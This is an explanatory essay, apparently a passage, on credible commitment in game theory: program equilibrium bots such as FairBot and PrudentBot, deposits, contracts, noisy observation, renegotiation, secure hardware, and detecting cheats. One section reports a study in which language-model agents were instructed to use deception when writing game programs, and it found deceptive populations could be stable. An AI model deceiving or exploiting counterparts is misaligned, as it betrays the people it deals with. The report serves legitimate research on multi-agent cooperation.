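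FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate, and the proof can be trusted if the axioms are sound. A player who faces FairBot therefore gets at most 2 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. Unlike the copying program, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different axioms.

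### Unconditional cooperators and other opponents

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 4 when it could have gotten 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They compare such a program to a cold virus that could mutate and make its host sicker but does not. Nobody thinks the host should repay the virus by infecting his friends. The comparison is weaker when defecting would harm a person, but it shows that unconditional cooperation need not come from someone who expects anything in return.

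The proposed remedy is PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests, but an unconditional cooperator fails the second. For the second proof, PrudentBot also has to assume that its axioms are consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate, but inconsistent axioms would supply such a proof, since they prove everything.

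Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed a variant in 2022 that is easier to follow. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When it plays against its copy, the two halves of this sentence describe the same behaviour, so the proof is simple and does not need Löb's theorem. A program that cooperates if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent defects" also cooperates with its copy. But the sentence is also true when the opponent always defects. The program therefore cooperates with that opponent and gets a payoff of 0.

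No program can be the best reply to every opponent, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal and did not find a satisfactory one.

### Limited reasoners

No one could run FairBot as described so far, because no general procedure can determine whether a given statement has a proof. If there is no proof, the search might never end. Critch therefore has FairBot check every proof of up to a certain number of characters and defect if none of them shows that the opponent will cooperate.

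If the limit on proof length is very low, two such programs find no proof of each other's cooperation and defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the programs cooperate once their limits are high enough. The limits need not be equal. The programs can be quite different, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates and has a higher limit for longer opponents.

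This makes the search finite, but Barasz and colleagues warn that even the finite versions might need intractably long computations. They ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet." Oesterheld likes the approach but wonders what programs anyone can really prove things about. Filan regards the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about another agent, but he does not know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

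### Programs that simulate each other

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returns to the idea of running the other program and finds a simple way to stop the endless loop. With a small probability *e*, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program to see how that program would act against it, and copies that action.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on, but each run has a chance *e* of being the last. On average there are 1/*e* runs, or ten if *e* is 0.1. The last run cooperates without simulating and the others copy it, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 4.

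Suppose Column instead submits a program that always defects. With probability *e*, Row's program cooperates and she gets 6. Otherwise it simulates her program, which defects, so it defects too and she gets 2. Her average payoff is 6*e* + 2(1 − *e*), or 2 + 4*e*. If *e* is below one half, this is less than the 4 she would get by cooperating. For example, if *e* is 0.1, her average payoff is 2.4.

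She also cannot gain by defecting only some of the time. If her program cooperates with probability *q*, Row's cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*, and her average payoff is 2 + 4*e* + (2 − 4*e*)*q*. If *e* is below one half, her payoff rises with *q* and reaches 4 when she always cooperates. The limit on *e* depends on the payoffs, and is two thirds in Oesterheld's example, where the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0.

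Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. His program treats each simulation like an earlier round. But it can still be exploited, because it sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects. The table below shows what each kind of program earns on average in the game with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 0.

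| Program | Against an exact copy | Against the same rule in a different text | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates with exact copies** | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **FairBot** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Simulates its opponent** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 − 2*e* |

Most of these methods also work with each other, which makes them more useful. In his later note, Oesterheld shows that the simulating program, FairBot and the variant by Critch, Dennis and Russell all cooperate with each other. PrudentBot does too, after a small adjustment that lets it accept an opponent that defects against unconditional defectors most of the time instead of always. The program that cooperates only with exact copies defects against all of them, and they defect against it, except that the simulating program still cooperates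 with probability *e*.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that Oesterheld's simulation method does not generally extend to games with three or more players. If each program simulates two others, which each simulate two more, the number of runs can grow without limit unless *e* is at least one half. In many games, a value that high would make defection profitable again.

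### The price of conditional commitment

Conditional commitments can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet published a "commitment folk theorem" on this in 2010, and Tennenholtz and others have proved similar results for programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states that, for programs, conditional commitment can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a one-shot game. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by some combination of moves, including random ones. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as she could secure while the other tried to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee herself 2 by defecting.

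The players can reach a given outcome by each submitting a program that plays its assigned part if the other program is the expected one and defects otherwise. Oesterheld describes to Filan an equilibrium in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, the first gets 4.8 and the second 2.4. The second player can't gain by submitting a different program, because the first player's program would then defect and she would get at most 2. The first player could even cooperate only half the time, which would give him 5 and her exactly 2. He could not defect all the time, because she would then get 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting.

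Mutual defection is an equilibrium too. If Row's program defects against everything, Column can do no better than submit one that does the same. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it rather than another equilibrium. Because there are several equilibria, even players who both want to cooperate can fail to do so. If Row submits the program for the 60% arrangement and Column submits one for equal cooperation, neither program meets the other's condition for cooperating, so both defect. Each player may also try to impose the equilibrium that favours her, which leads to the threats and races discussed later.

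### When people and language models write the programs

People have tried such commitments in tournaments, with mixed success. Filan took part in one where entrants wrote short JavaScript programs that could read each other. Many of the programs simply searched the opponent's text for code that seemed to commit it to cooperating. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, from around 2014, in which programs looked for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. Such a search is easy to run, but a program can contain a cooperative phrase that has no effect on what it does.

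Language models can now read programs more thoroughly than that. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had them predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% when all comments were removed and every meaningful name in the code was replaced with a random string, so its accuracy depended little on comments and names. All the models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

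This is encouraging for conditional commitment, but a model that is wrong about one program in eight would sometimes cooperate with a defector or punish a cooperator. The test was also easier than the problem Löb's theorem addresses, because the opponent never changed its behaviour and had no program to analyse in return.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent submitted a program that could read the other's code, and the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before writing its next program, each agent could see its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

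Every type generally did best against the agents instructed not to exploit anyone. The other two types exploited these agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which higher-earning types became more common. A population of only non-exploiting agents was stable, but so was a population of only deceptive agents. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid and could take coins at each other's expense, the simple payoff maximisers took over.

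The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, responding to what the opponent had done rather than to what its code showed it would do. The agents still adapted to each other between stages, and only about 10% of their later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous one. But since the programs read less code after the first stage, much of the cooperation may have come from repeated play rather than conditional commitment. A single round with programs that the players could not revise would test the theory better.

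Lin and colleagues independently developed a related method. Their language model reads the opponent's program and repeatedly rewrites its own, using the resulting payoffs and automatic checks of whether the code runs. They report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. The main problem in these games is finding matching plans, so the results are better evidence that models can respond to each other's code than that they can cooperate when they could gain by defecting.

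## How a commitment is made believable

When programs read each other's source code in a tournament, the players assume that the organisers will run exactly the code each of them submitted. Someone who relies on a contract or a deposit has no such assurance, so he must know that the other party has made the commitment and have some reason to expect it to hold. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, trace both requirements to Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where a commitment must be irreversible and its maker must communicate it reliably to her rival.

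A commitment can meet one requirement and fail the other. If a woman leaves a deposit with her brother, everyone may know about it, but few will expect him to keep the money if she breaks her word. If she leaves it with a strict stranger and tells nobody, the commitment will bind her but won't influence anyone else.

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first player gets 4 if both players cooperate, 0 if he cooperates and the second player defects, and 2 if he defects. He should therefore cooperate only if he thinks she is at least 50% likely to cooperate in return. Suppose she would defect without an enforceable contract, and he is 70% sure that she has signed the contract she describes and 70% sure that a court would enforce it. Either doubt alone would leave a 70% chance that she cooperates, which is enough for him to cooperate. Together they reduce the chance to 49%, so he does slightly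 better by defecting.

### Schelling's means of commitment

The simplest method is a deposit that the second player forfeits if she cheats. With the payoffs used here, it must be more than 2. The first player must check that the money exists, that its holder can tell whether the second player cheated, and that she will not get it back after forfeiting it.

If she signs a contract instead, she need not hand over any money in advance. The first player then has to ask whether a court has authority over her, whether she owns anything it could seize, and whether cheating would leave evidence that the court accepts. A promise to work hard is difficult to enforce because breaking it leaves little such evidence, even when both sides know that one of them broke it.

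A delegate can commit his employer if he has instructions that nobody can change or motives of his own. Schelling's example of the second is the use of thugs and sadists to collect extortion money, since a victim can believe that they will carry out a threat even if their employer might not. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives more ordinary examples, such as lawyers who represent buyers and agents who represent athletes. The other party has to know the delegate's instructions or motives, and also that his employer cannot overrule him. The delegate's own word is weak evidence of this, because a salesman who had the authority to lower the price would also say that he didn't.

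When an army burns the bridge behind it to rule out retreat, the enemy can see the fire. This makes a burned bridge easier to verify than a deposit or a contract, because the enemy doesn't have to trust someone to hold the deposit or a judge to enforce the contract. The enemy still needs to be sure that the river has no ford and that the army has no boats.

A player can also announce what she will do and then cut off communication, so that nobody can talk her out of it. Suppose two friends want to meet, and each would prefer the other to do the walking. One sends a message that she is waiting at the station and that her phone is about to die. If her friend believes her, he has to walk, because he can't propose another place. But her silence is poor evidence that the phone is dead, since she would be just as silent if she were ignoring him. She also risks making herself unreachable for nothing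 if her message never arrives.

### When a costly signal separates the honest from cheats

Sometimes the first player cannot inspect any device and has to rely on an outward sign of honesty. Suppose some second players are honest and repay cooperation, while others are cheats who defect. The first player cannot tell them apart, and he thinks cheats are common enough that he would defect without further evidence. But he will trust anyone who shows a certain sign, such as an expensive office.

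An honest player gets 4 if the first player trusts her, a cheat gets 6, and either gets 2 if he does not. His trust is therefore worth R − P = 2 to an honest player and T − P = 4 to a cheat. If acquiring the sign reduces a player's payoff by less than 2, both kinds will acquire it and the first player learns nothing. If the reduction is between 2 and 4, only cheats will acquire it, and if it is above 4, nobody will. No reduction leads only honest players to acquire the sign, and changing the payoffs does not help, because T is greater than R in every prisoner's dilemma and so a cheat always gains more from being trusted.

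A sign can separate honest players from cheats only if it costs an honest player at most 2 and a cheat at least 4 (in general, at most R − P and at least T − P, respectively). In an audit, for example, an honest trader might lose 1 in staff time by opening her accounts, while a cheat would have to spend 5 on forging a second set. The first player needs to know how hard the sign is to fake, and he cannot learn that from what an honest trader spent on it.

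The costs can also differ because an honest trader uses the sign for longer. Suppose a shop front costs 20 and each customer comes only once. An honest trader recovers the cost after ten customers and a cheat after five, so the shop front deters the cheat only if other customers find out about her before she has cheated five.

A deposit of 3 would be too small to separate the two kinds of person by this test, but it can still secure cooperation. A self-interested cheat who has posted it does better by cooperating, just as she would if she faced a fine of 3. The first player needs to know only that the deposit is real, not what kind of person she is. Commitment has this advantage over signalling because it can work on people who would otherwise cheat.

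### What happens if the observer might be mistaken

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that a commitment loses its advantage if there is even a slight chance that the other player observes it incorrectly. In the game of Row and Column, for example, Column gets 3 instead of 2 if Row sees that she has given up her option U, because he then plays No-D. Suppose Row instead receives a report on whether she has given up U, and both know that the report is wrong one time in a hundred.

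There is no equilibrium in which Column always gives up U. Row would expect her to do so, so he would dismiss any report that she had kept it as an error and play No-D anyway. Column could then keep U, play it and get 4 instead of 3. The only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising) is therefore the old one, in which Column plays U, Row plays D whatever the report, and each gets 2. The argument holds even if the report is wrong only one time in a million. It fails only if the report is never wrong, because Row then has to believe it.

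Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. They showed that the game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome when the error is small.

Let *e* be the chance of a wrong report. In this equilibrium, Column gives up U with probability 1 − *e*. Row plays No-D if the report says that she has given it up. If the report says that she has kept it, either she gave it up and the report is wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*, or she kept it and the report is right, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*). These probabilities are equal, so Row is indifferent between his moves. He then plays No-D with probability (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*), which makes Column indifferent between giving up U and keeping it. She gets 2.99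 on average if the report is wrong one time in a hundred, and 2.875 if it is wrong one time in ten, which is still far above the 2 she would get without commitment.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, used Bagwell's example to compute how accurate the report must be. In that example, the payoffs for the player who commits are Column's plus 2, so the strategic problem is the same. The high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time. There is also a third equilibrium, in which the player seldom commits, so the theory needs a reason to favour the better one. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a theory of equilibrium selection that selects the better one. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that games with more players also approximately preserve at least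 one of their commitment outcomes when the noise is small, except in special cases.

Column's occasional failures to commit protect her commitment because they give Row a reason to read the report. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that real observers have such a reason anyway, since they are never quite certain of another person's preferences or rationality. Suppose Row thinks that one Column in ten would never commit, and the report has an error rate of 1%. If he reads that she has kept U, he concludes that this is about 92% likely to be true, and he plays D. An ordinary Column then gets 2.98 by giving up U and 2.02 by keeping it, so she gives it up every time.

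This answer to Bagwell is persuasive because his result requires Row to be so sure of Column's choice that no evidence could change Row's mind, and few people are that sure about a stranger.

A similar problem arises if Row can see the commitment perfectly but has to pay to look. If he is certain that Column has given up U, he won't pay, and she can safely keep it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including quantity competition between firms, even a small cost of looking leaves the players with the same payoffs as if looking were impossible. Commitment regains its value in these games if the players are less than fully rational. In the game of Row and Column, mixed strategies are enough to restore it. If looking costs 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which Column gives up U nine times in ten and gets her full 3, while Row looks half the time and plays No-D whenever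 he does not look. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, likewise finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in contests where the second player pays for a more or less precise view of the first.

### Huck and Müller's experiment

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin. They gave the first mover the same payoffs as Column, at 1.6 German marks per point. She wrote her choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or a false report on the outside. The second player had to choose before opening the envelope. When there was no noise, he saw her decision sheet instead. Each condition had 20 pairs, and players changed partners after every round. The table shows how many first movers chose the equivalent of giving up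 U.

| Chance of a false report | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **1%** | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| **10%** | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Bagwell's prediction was fairly accurate in the first round with 10% noise but inaccurate after that. In a further ten-round session with the same noise, 3 of 11 first movers made the commitment at the start, and 9 of 11 did so in each of the last three rounds. Second movers mostly treated reports as accurate. Across the noisy sessions, they ignored a report of commitment in only 16 of 212 cases, and the first movers learned to rely on this. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), the published version, covers four treatments and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

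Oddly, commitment became no more common in the condition without noise. Huck and Müller think the students got bored with such a simple game and changed their moves for variety. A more important limit is that chance alone produced the false reports, so the first movers could not make a false report of commitment more likely, as someone who wanted to exploit a trusting partner would try to do.

### Contracts that the other party cannot see

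Suppose Column hires an agent to play for her, and Row knows this but cannot see the agent's contract. She wants Row to believe that the contract rewards No-U. If he believed it, he would play No-D, and she could get 4 instead of 3 by secretly rewarding U. Row can work this out, so he plays D.

Katz (1991) proved a general result in *Game-Playing Agents* that hiring agents under unobservable contracts does not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes, provided everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that employer and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically do not hold. When they fail, an employer may have to write a contract that motivates the agent or shares risk with him, and its terms may commit the agent as a side effect.

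Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, describe a case in which the act of hiring is itself informative. One player offers another either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest if she accepts. If she refuses, both get nothing. Playing for herself, she would accept $1, so the first player offers $1. Suppose she can instead hire a delegate to respond for her, at a total cost of less than $4. The contract is either tough, paying the delegate only if he refuses $1 or accepts $5, or weak, paying him for accepting either offer.

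The first player sees that she has hired a delegate but does not see the contract. He does best with a high offer if he thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the contract is tough, because a low offer would then earn him $5 at most one time in five. In one equilibrium, he assumes that any contract is weak and she hires nobody. Koçkesen and Ok find this implausible because a weak contract would leave her with less than the $1 she could have had on her own, so she is unlikely to have paid for one. If the first player reasons this way, seeing that she has a delegate is enough to make him offer $5.

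### Contracts that both signatories want to cancel

Koçkesen and Ok assume that the player and her delegate cannot change the contract once the game has begun. Without this assumption, the first player could make the low offer anyway. If the delegate followed the contract, he would have to refuse, and he and his employer would have nothing to share. They could instead cancel the contract, accept the offer and divide the $1.

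The same thing can happen to a deposit in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the second player leaves 3 with a third party, who keeps it if she cheats. Once the first player has cooperated, the second gets 4 if she also cooperates, and the third party returns her deposit and earns nothing. She offers him 1 to release her from the commitment. If he agrees, she cheats, gets 6, and has 5 left after paying him. Both are better off, so the first player should expect this and refuse to cooperate. A larger deposit would not help, because the third party would still earn nothing from it if she kept her word.

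Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, state that a commitment contract has no strategic effect if the parties can renegotiate it without friction. A bond, for example, commits nobody if both signatories would later agree to cancel it.

One remedy is to make the deposit payable to the first player, so that nobody can release her without his consent. If he released her and she cheated, he would lose 4, so he would ask at least 4 for his consent. She would gain only 2 by cheating, so they cannot agree on a price. This works because mutual cooperation produces a total of 8 and cheating only 6.

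Obstacles to renegotiation can also preserve a commitment. In one of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, a bargainer signs a contract under which she pays a third party less if she refuses an offer than if she accepts it. The difference is just enough to make her willing to refuse a low offer. When a low offer comes, she and the third party would both gain if she accepted it and paid him a reduced fee. But he never sees the offer, and as far as he knows, she has received a good one and wants to pay him less. He therefore rejects the change, and the contract holds. Such ignorance does not always help. In another example, a sequential game in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, only the outcome that would occur without contracts survives renegotiation.

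In a 1988 model by Mathias Dewatripont, a firm signs a contract with a labour union to discourage a competitor from entering its market. By the time the firm and the union could renegotiate, the firm has private information that affects its profits. This makes it harder for them to agree on a change, so the contract may keep the competitor out.

### Published code, smart contracts and secure hardware

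Computers can do some of the work of courts and deposit holders. A player who publishes her program lets others study in advance how it will respond to them, but they cannot tell from the text whether it is the program that will play. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that schemes based on reading code run into difficulty if others cannot inspect all of the code or if its owner can change it afterward.

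A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers. A player can lock a deposit in it under rules that anyone can read, and the players don't have to trust any one person to hold the money. But the program can act only on what the ledger records. If cooperating means helping with a harvest, somebody has to report whether the help came, and the first player has to trust that person much as he would a judge. He should also check whether the rules let anyone replace the program. Even then, he can't tell from the ledger whether the person who would receive the forfeited deposit has privately agreed to give it back.

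Secure hardware helps players verify which program another player is running. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects the code and data inside it, even from the machine's owner. The processor can produce a signed statement identifying the code, which is called remote attestation. Another player checks this statement against the published program before relying on that program. According to Schlegel and Sun, this protection slows some recent AI chips by at most about 7%, so it is practical even for large language models.

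Schlegel and Sun use this hardware for an unusual commitment, a promise to forget. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer of information wants to inspect it before paying, but has no reason to pay once he has seen it. The seller can safely show the information to an AI agent acting for the buyer if the agent inspects it inside secure hardware that deletes the information unless he buys. A human buyer could not make this promise believable, because nobody can verify that a person has forgotten something. Schlegel and Sun's argument is theoretical, and they did not test it with real traders.

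The guarantee is incomplete. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that have extracted secrets from such hardware by timing its use of memory or observing which parts of memory it reads. An agent might also keep a hidden copy of the information somewhere the hardware does not control. If the attested program is a language model, the other player learns which model it is but still has to predict what it will do.

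## Faked commitments and how well they are detected

Once people rely on a sign of commitment, cheats have a reason to copy it. A cheat gains 4 if the first player trusts her, so she will not pay 5 to forge accounts like an honest trader's. But if somebody starts selling forgeries for 3, every cheat will buy one. Good accounts will then no longer show who is honest, and the honest trader may lose her customers too, even though she has changed nothing.

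In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first player does better by cooperating with someone who shows a sign of commitment as long as more than half of the people who show it are honest. Cheats can therefore become quite common before anyone stops trusting the sign.

People can inspect a contract or a deposit, but they can judge someone's disposition to keep their word only from how that person looks, talks and behaves, if it shows at all. Much of the research on faked commitment is therefore about how well people can judge each other's trustworthiness, and how well they would need to.

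### How much detection Gauthier's argument needs

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a self-interested person has reason to become someone who keeps agreements. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for himself at the time, so he defects in every one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she believes share her disposition and defects against everyone else. Whether she acts rationally when she cooperates is a separate question.

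If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would get 4 from each other and straightforward maximizers would get 2 from everyone. If nobody could see anyone else's disposition, straightforward maximizers would do at least as well as constrained maximizers, because they would lose no partners and could exploit anyone who trusted them. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

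Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to recognise a straightforward one, who then exploits her. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. In all other encounters both players defect and get 2. With payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, the possible results are as follows:

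| | Meets a constrained maximizer (chance *r*) | Meets a straightforward maximizer (chance 1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer gets** | 4 with chance *p*, otherwise 2 | 0 with chance *q*, otherwise 2 |
| **Straightforward maximizer gets** | 6 with chance *q*, otherwise 2 | 2 |

A constrained maximizer averages 2 + 2*rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q*. The middle term is her gain from cooperation, and the last is her loss to exploiters. A straightforward maximizer averages 2 + 4*rq*. The constrained maximizer does better if *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, that is, if *p*/*q* exceeds (*r* + 1)/*r*.

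For other payoffs, *p*/*q* must exceed (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − *r*)(P − S)/(*r*(R − P)). Gauthier derives this condition in chapter VI with T set to 1 and S to 0. His numerical example uses the payoffs used here divided by 6, so mutual cooperation pays 2/3 and mutual defection 1/3, and he gets the same threshold, (*r* + 1)/*r*.

Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, so *p*/*q* must exceed 3 for them to earn more than straightforward maximizers. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, the ratio is 6, and constrained maximizers earn 2.5 while straightforward ones earn 2.2. If *q* rises to 0.3, the ratio falls to 2, and constrained maximizers earn 2.3 while straightforward ones earn 2.6.

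The required ratio also depends on the share of constrained maximizers in the population, falling from 11 when they make up 10% to about 2.1 when they make up 90%. With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.1, they do better than straightforward maximizers only if they make up more than 20% of the population. Straightforward maximizers then have reason to become constrained, while below 20% the incentive is reversed. A lone constrained maximizer has nobody to cooperate with and still risks exploitation, so on Gauthier's argument she has no reason to be the first.

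Gauthier had earlier reasoned that a constrained maximizer does better simply because she has some chance of cooperating and a straightforward maximizer has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this by pointing out that her chance of cooperating must be high enough to outweigh her losses when others exploit her. It adds that detection ability is not enough, because each player's ability must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A constrained maximizer who correctly recognises another must still consider whether the other will recognise her, because the other will defect otherwise.

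### Misreadings between constrained maximizers

Gauthier's calculation assumes that two constrained maximizers either recognise each other or both defect. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, where one recognises the other and cooperates, but the other mistakes her for a cheat and defects.

Suppose that each constrained maximizer recognises another with probability *h*, independently of whether the other recognises it, and mistakes a cheat for a constrained maximizer with probability *m*. By accident, only one of two constrained maximizers may recognise the other. It then cooperates and gets 0, while the other defects and gets 6. Their average of 3 is more than the 2 each would get if neither had cooperated, so these accidents raise the average earnings of constrained maximizers, although the one who cooperates does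 worse. If the sucker's payoff were −4 instead of 0, the average would be 1 and accidents would lower their average earnings.

With the original payoffs, the new condition is that *h*/*m* must exceed (*r* + 1)/*r*. This has the same form as before but is easier to satisfy, because it uses how often each person is right instead of how often both are. Two people who judge independently must each be right about 77% of the time to recognise each other 60% of the time, and the condition now uses the 77%.

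Franssen's second, more serious objection is that Gauthier's reasoning fits one person who enters a population that follows fixed rules. The newcomer can take *r* as given and pick the disposition that pays better. But when two rational people are both choosing their dispositions, neither can take the other's as given.

With the figures above, where *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, someone facing a constrained maximizer averages 3.2 by being one too and 2.4 by being a straightforward maximizer. Someone facing a straightforward maximizer averages 1.8 by being constrained and 2 by being straightforward. As in the stag hunt, each wants to be a constrained maximizer only if the other is, so each still needs a reason to expect that the other will be. Franssen concludes that two rational actors will both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

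### Emotions as guarantors

Gauthier does not explain how someone acquires a disposition that others can read. In 1987, the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank each offered an explanation, arguing that emotions can serve as commitment devices. If guilt about cheating would bother a woman more than a loss of 2, she prefers to cooperate, just as she would if she faced an equivalent fine. Anger can similarly make someone prefer to carry out a costly threat, and neither commitment needs a court to enforce it.

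Guilt that nobody else can detect can't win trust, just as a secret deposit can't. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, therefore sees an advantage in blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people will trust a known blusher in situations where they would trust nobody else. If Parfit's traveller had a conscience strong enough to make him pay, and was known to blush when he lied, the driver would believe his promise and take him home.

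The theory therefore works only if the emotion both makes a person cooperate when they would gain more by cheating and produces a visible symptom that people without the emotion cannot easily fake.

### Why cheats survive in Frank's model

If cheats looked exactly like cooperators, people would pair up at random. With a share *x* of cooperators, a cooperator would average 4*x* and a cheat 2 + 4*x*. Cheats would always earn 2 more, so cooperators would die out. At the other extreme, Frank imagines in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that every defector is born with a D on the forehead. Cooperators would then deal only with each other and earn 4, while cheats, left with each other, would earn 2 and die out.

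Frank's model lies between these extremes. Cooperators can tell who is a cheat, but only by examining people closely, which reduces their payoff by 1. A cooperator who does this is sure to find another cooperator and ends up with 4 − 1 = 3. If she picks a partner at random instead, she averages 4*x*, where *x* is the proportion of cooperators in the population. Examining people is therefore worthwhile only if 4*x* is less than 3, which means *x* is below 75%.

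When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they examine their partners and earn 3. Cheats can pair only with each other and earn 2, so cooperators become more common. Above 75%, cooperators stop examining their partners. They earn slightly more than 3, but cheats now earn more than 5, so cheats become more common. The population therefore returns to 75% cooperators from either side. Cheats never disappear, because cooperators have less reason to look for them when they are rare.

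The population would settle at 87.5% cooperators if the examination cost 0.5, and at 62.5% if it cost 1.5. If it cost more than 2, cooperators who paid for it would earn less than cheats earn when paired with each other, and cooperation would collapse.

This differs from Gauthier's calculation, where detection is equally good however many cheats there are, so one disposition or the other eventually takes over. Frank's version is more realistic in that people examine partners less when cheats are rare. But it assumes that the examination never gives a wrong answer and that cooperators can turn partners away.

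### When cheats learn the signal

A signal that is hard to fake at first can still fail. The economist Arthur Robson gave the standard example in 1990 and called it the secret handshake. In a population where everyone defects and gets 2, a few newcomers have a handshake that nobody else uses. They cooperate with anyone who gives it and defect on the rest, so they get 4 from each other and 2 from everyone else. They spread because they do better than the original defectors.

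In the prisoner's dilemma, however, their success does not last. Someone who gives the handshake and then defects gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. These imitators spread in turn until the handshake no longer signals cooperation and everyone gets 2 again. Cooperation could restart with a new handshake, but imitators could learn that one too.

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, raise the same problem for emotional signals. Even if cheats currently find a sincere expression difficult to produce, any mutation that let them produce it as easily as cooperators do would spread. The paper also cites theoretical work in which guilt and accurate prediction together fail to keep unconditional defectors out. But the same work suggests that if deceivers and sceptical observers keep adapting to each other, the result can be frequent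 cooperation with occasional exploitation.

Binmore (2006) is more dismissive of the idea that people reliably signal their dispositions through involuntary expressions. He traces it back through Frank to Gauthier, and confesses to "a weary sense of déjà vu" at each revival of arguments he thought had been laid to rest. But theory alone cannot settle whether such signals are reliable, because that depends on how well observers can detect cheats at a given time, which researchers can measure.

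### Agreements that players accept in order to break

Cheats can fake an explicit agreement more easily than an emotion, because they only have to say yes. The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues have studied this in a series of evolutionary models. In one from 2013, some players offer an agreement to cooperate and give up some of their payoff to arrange it. Others accept the agreement and then defect, but must compensate the player they cheated.

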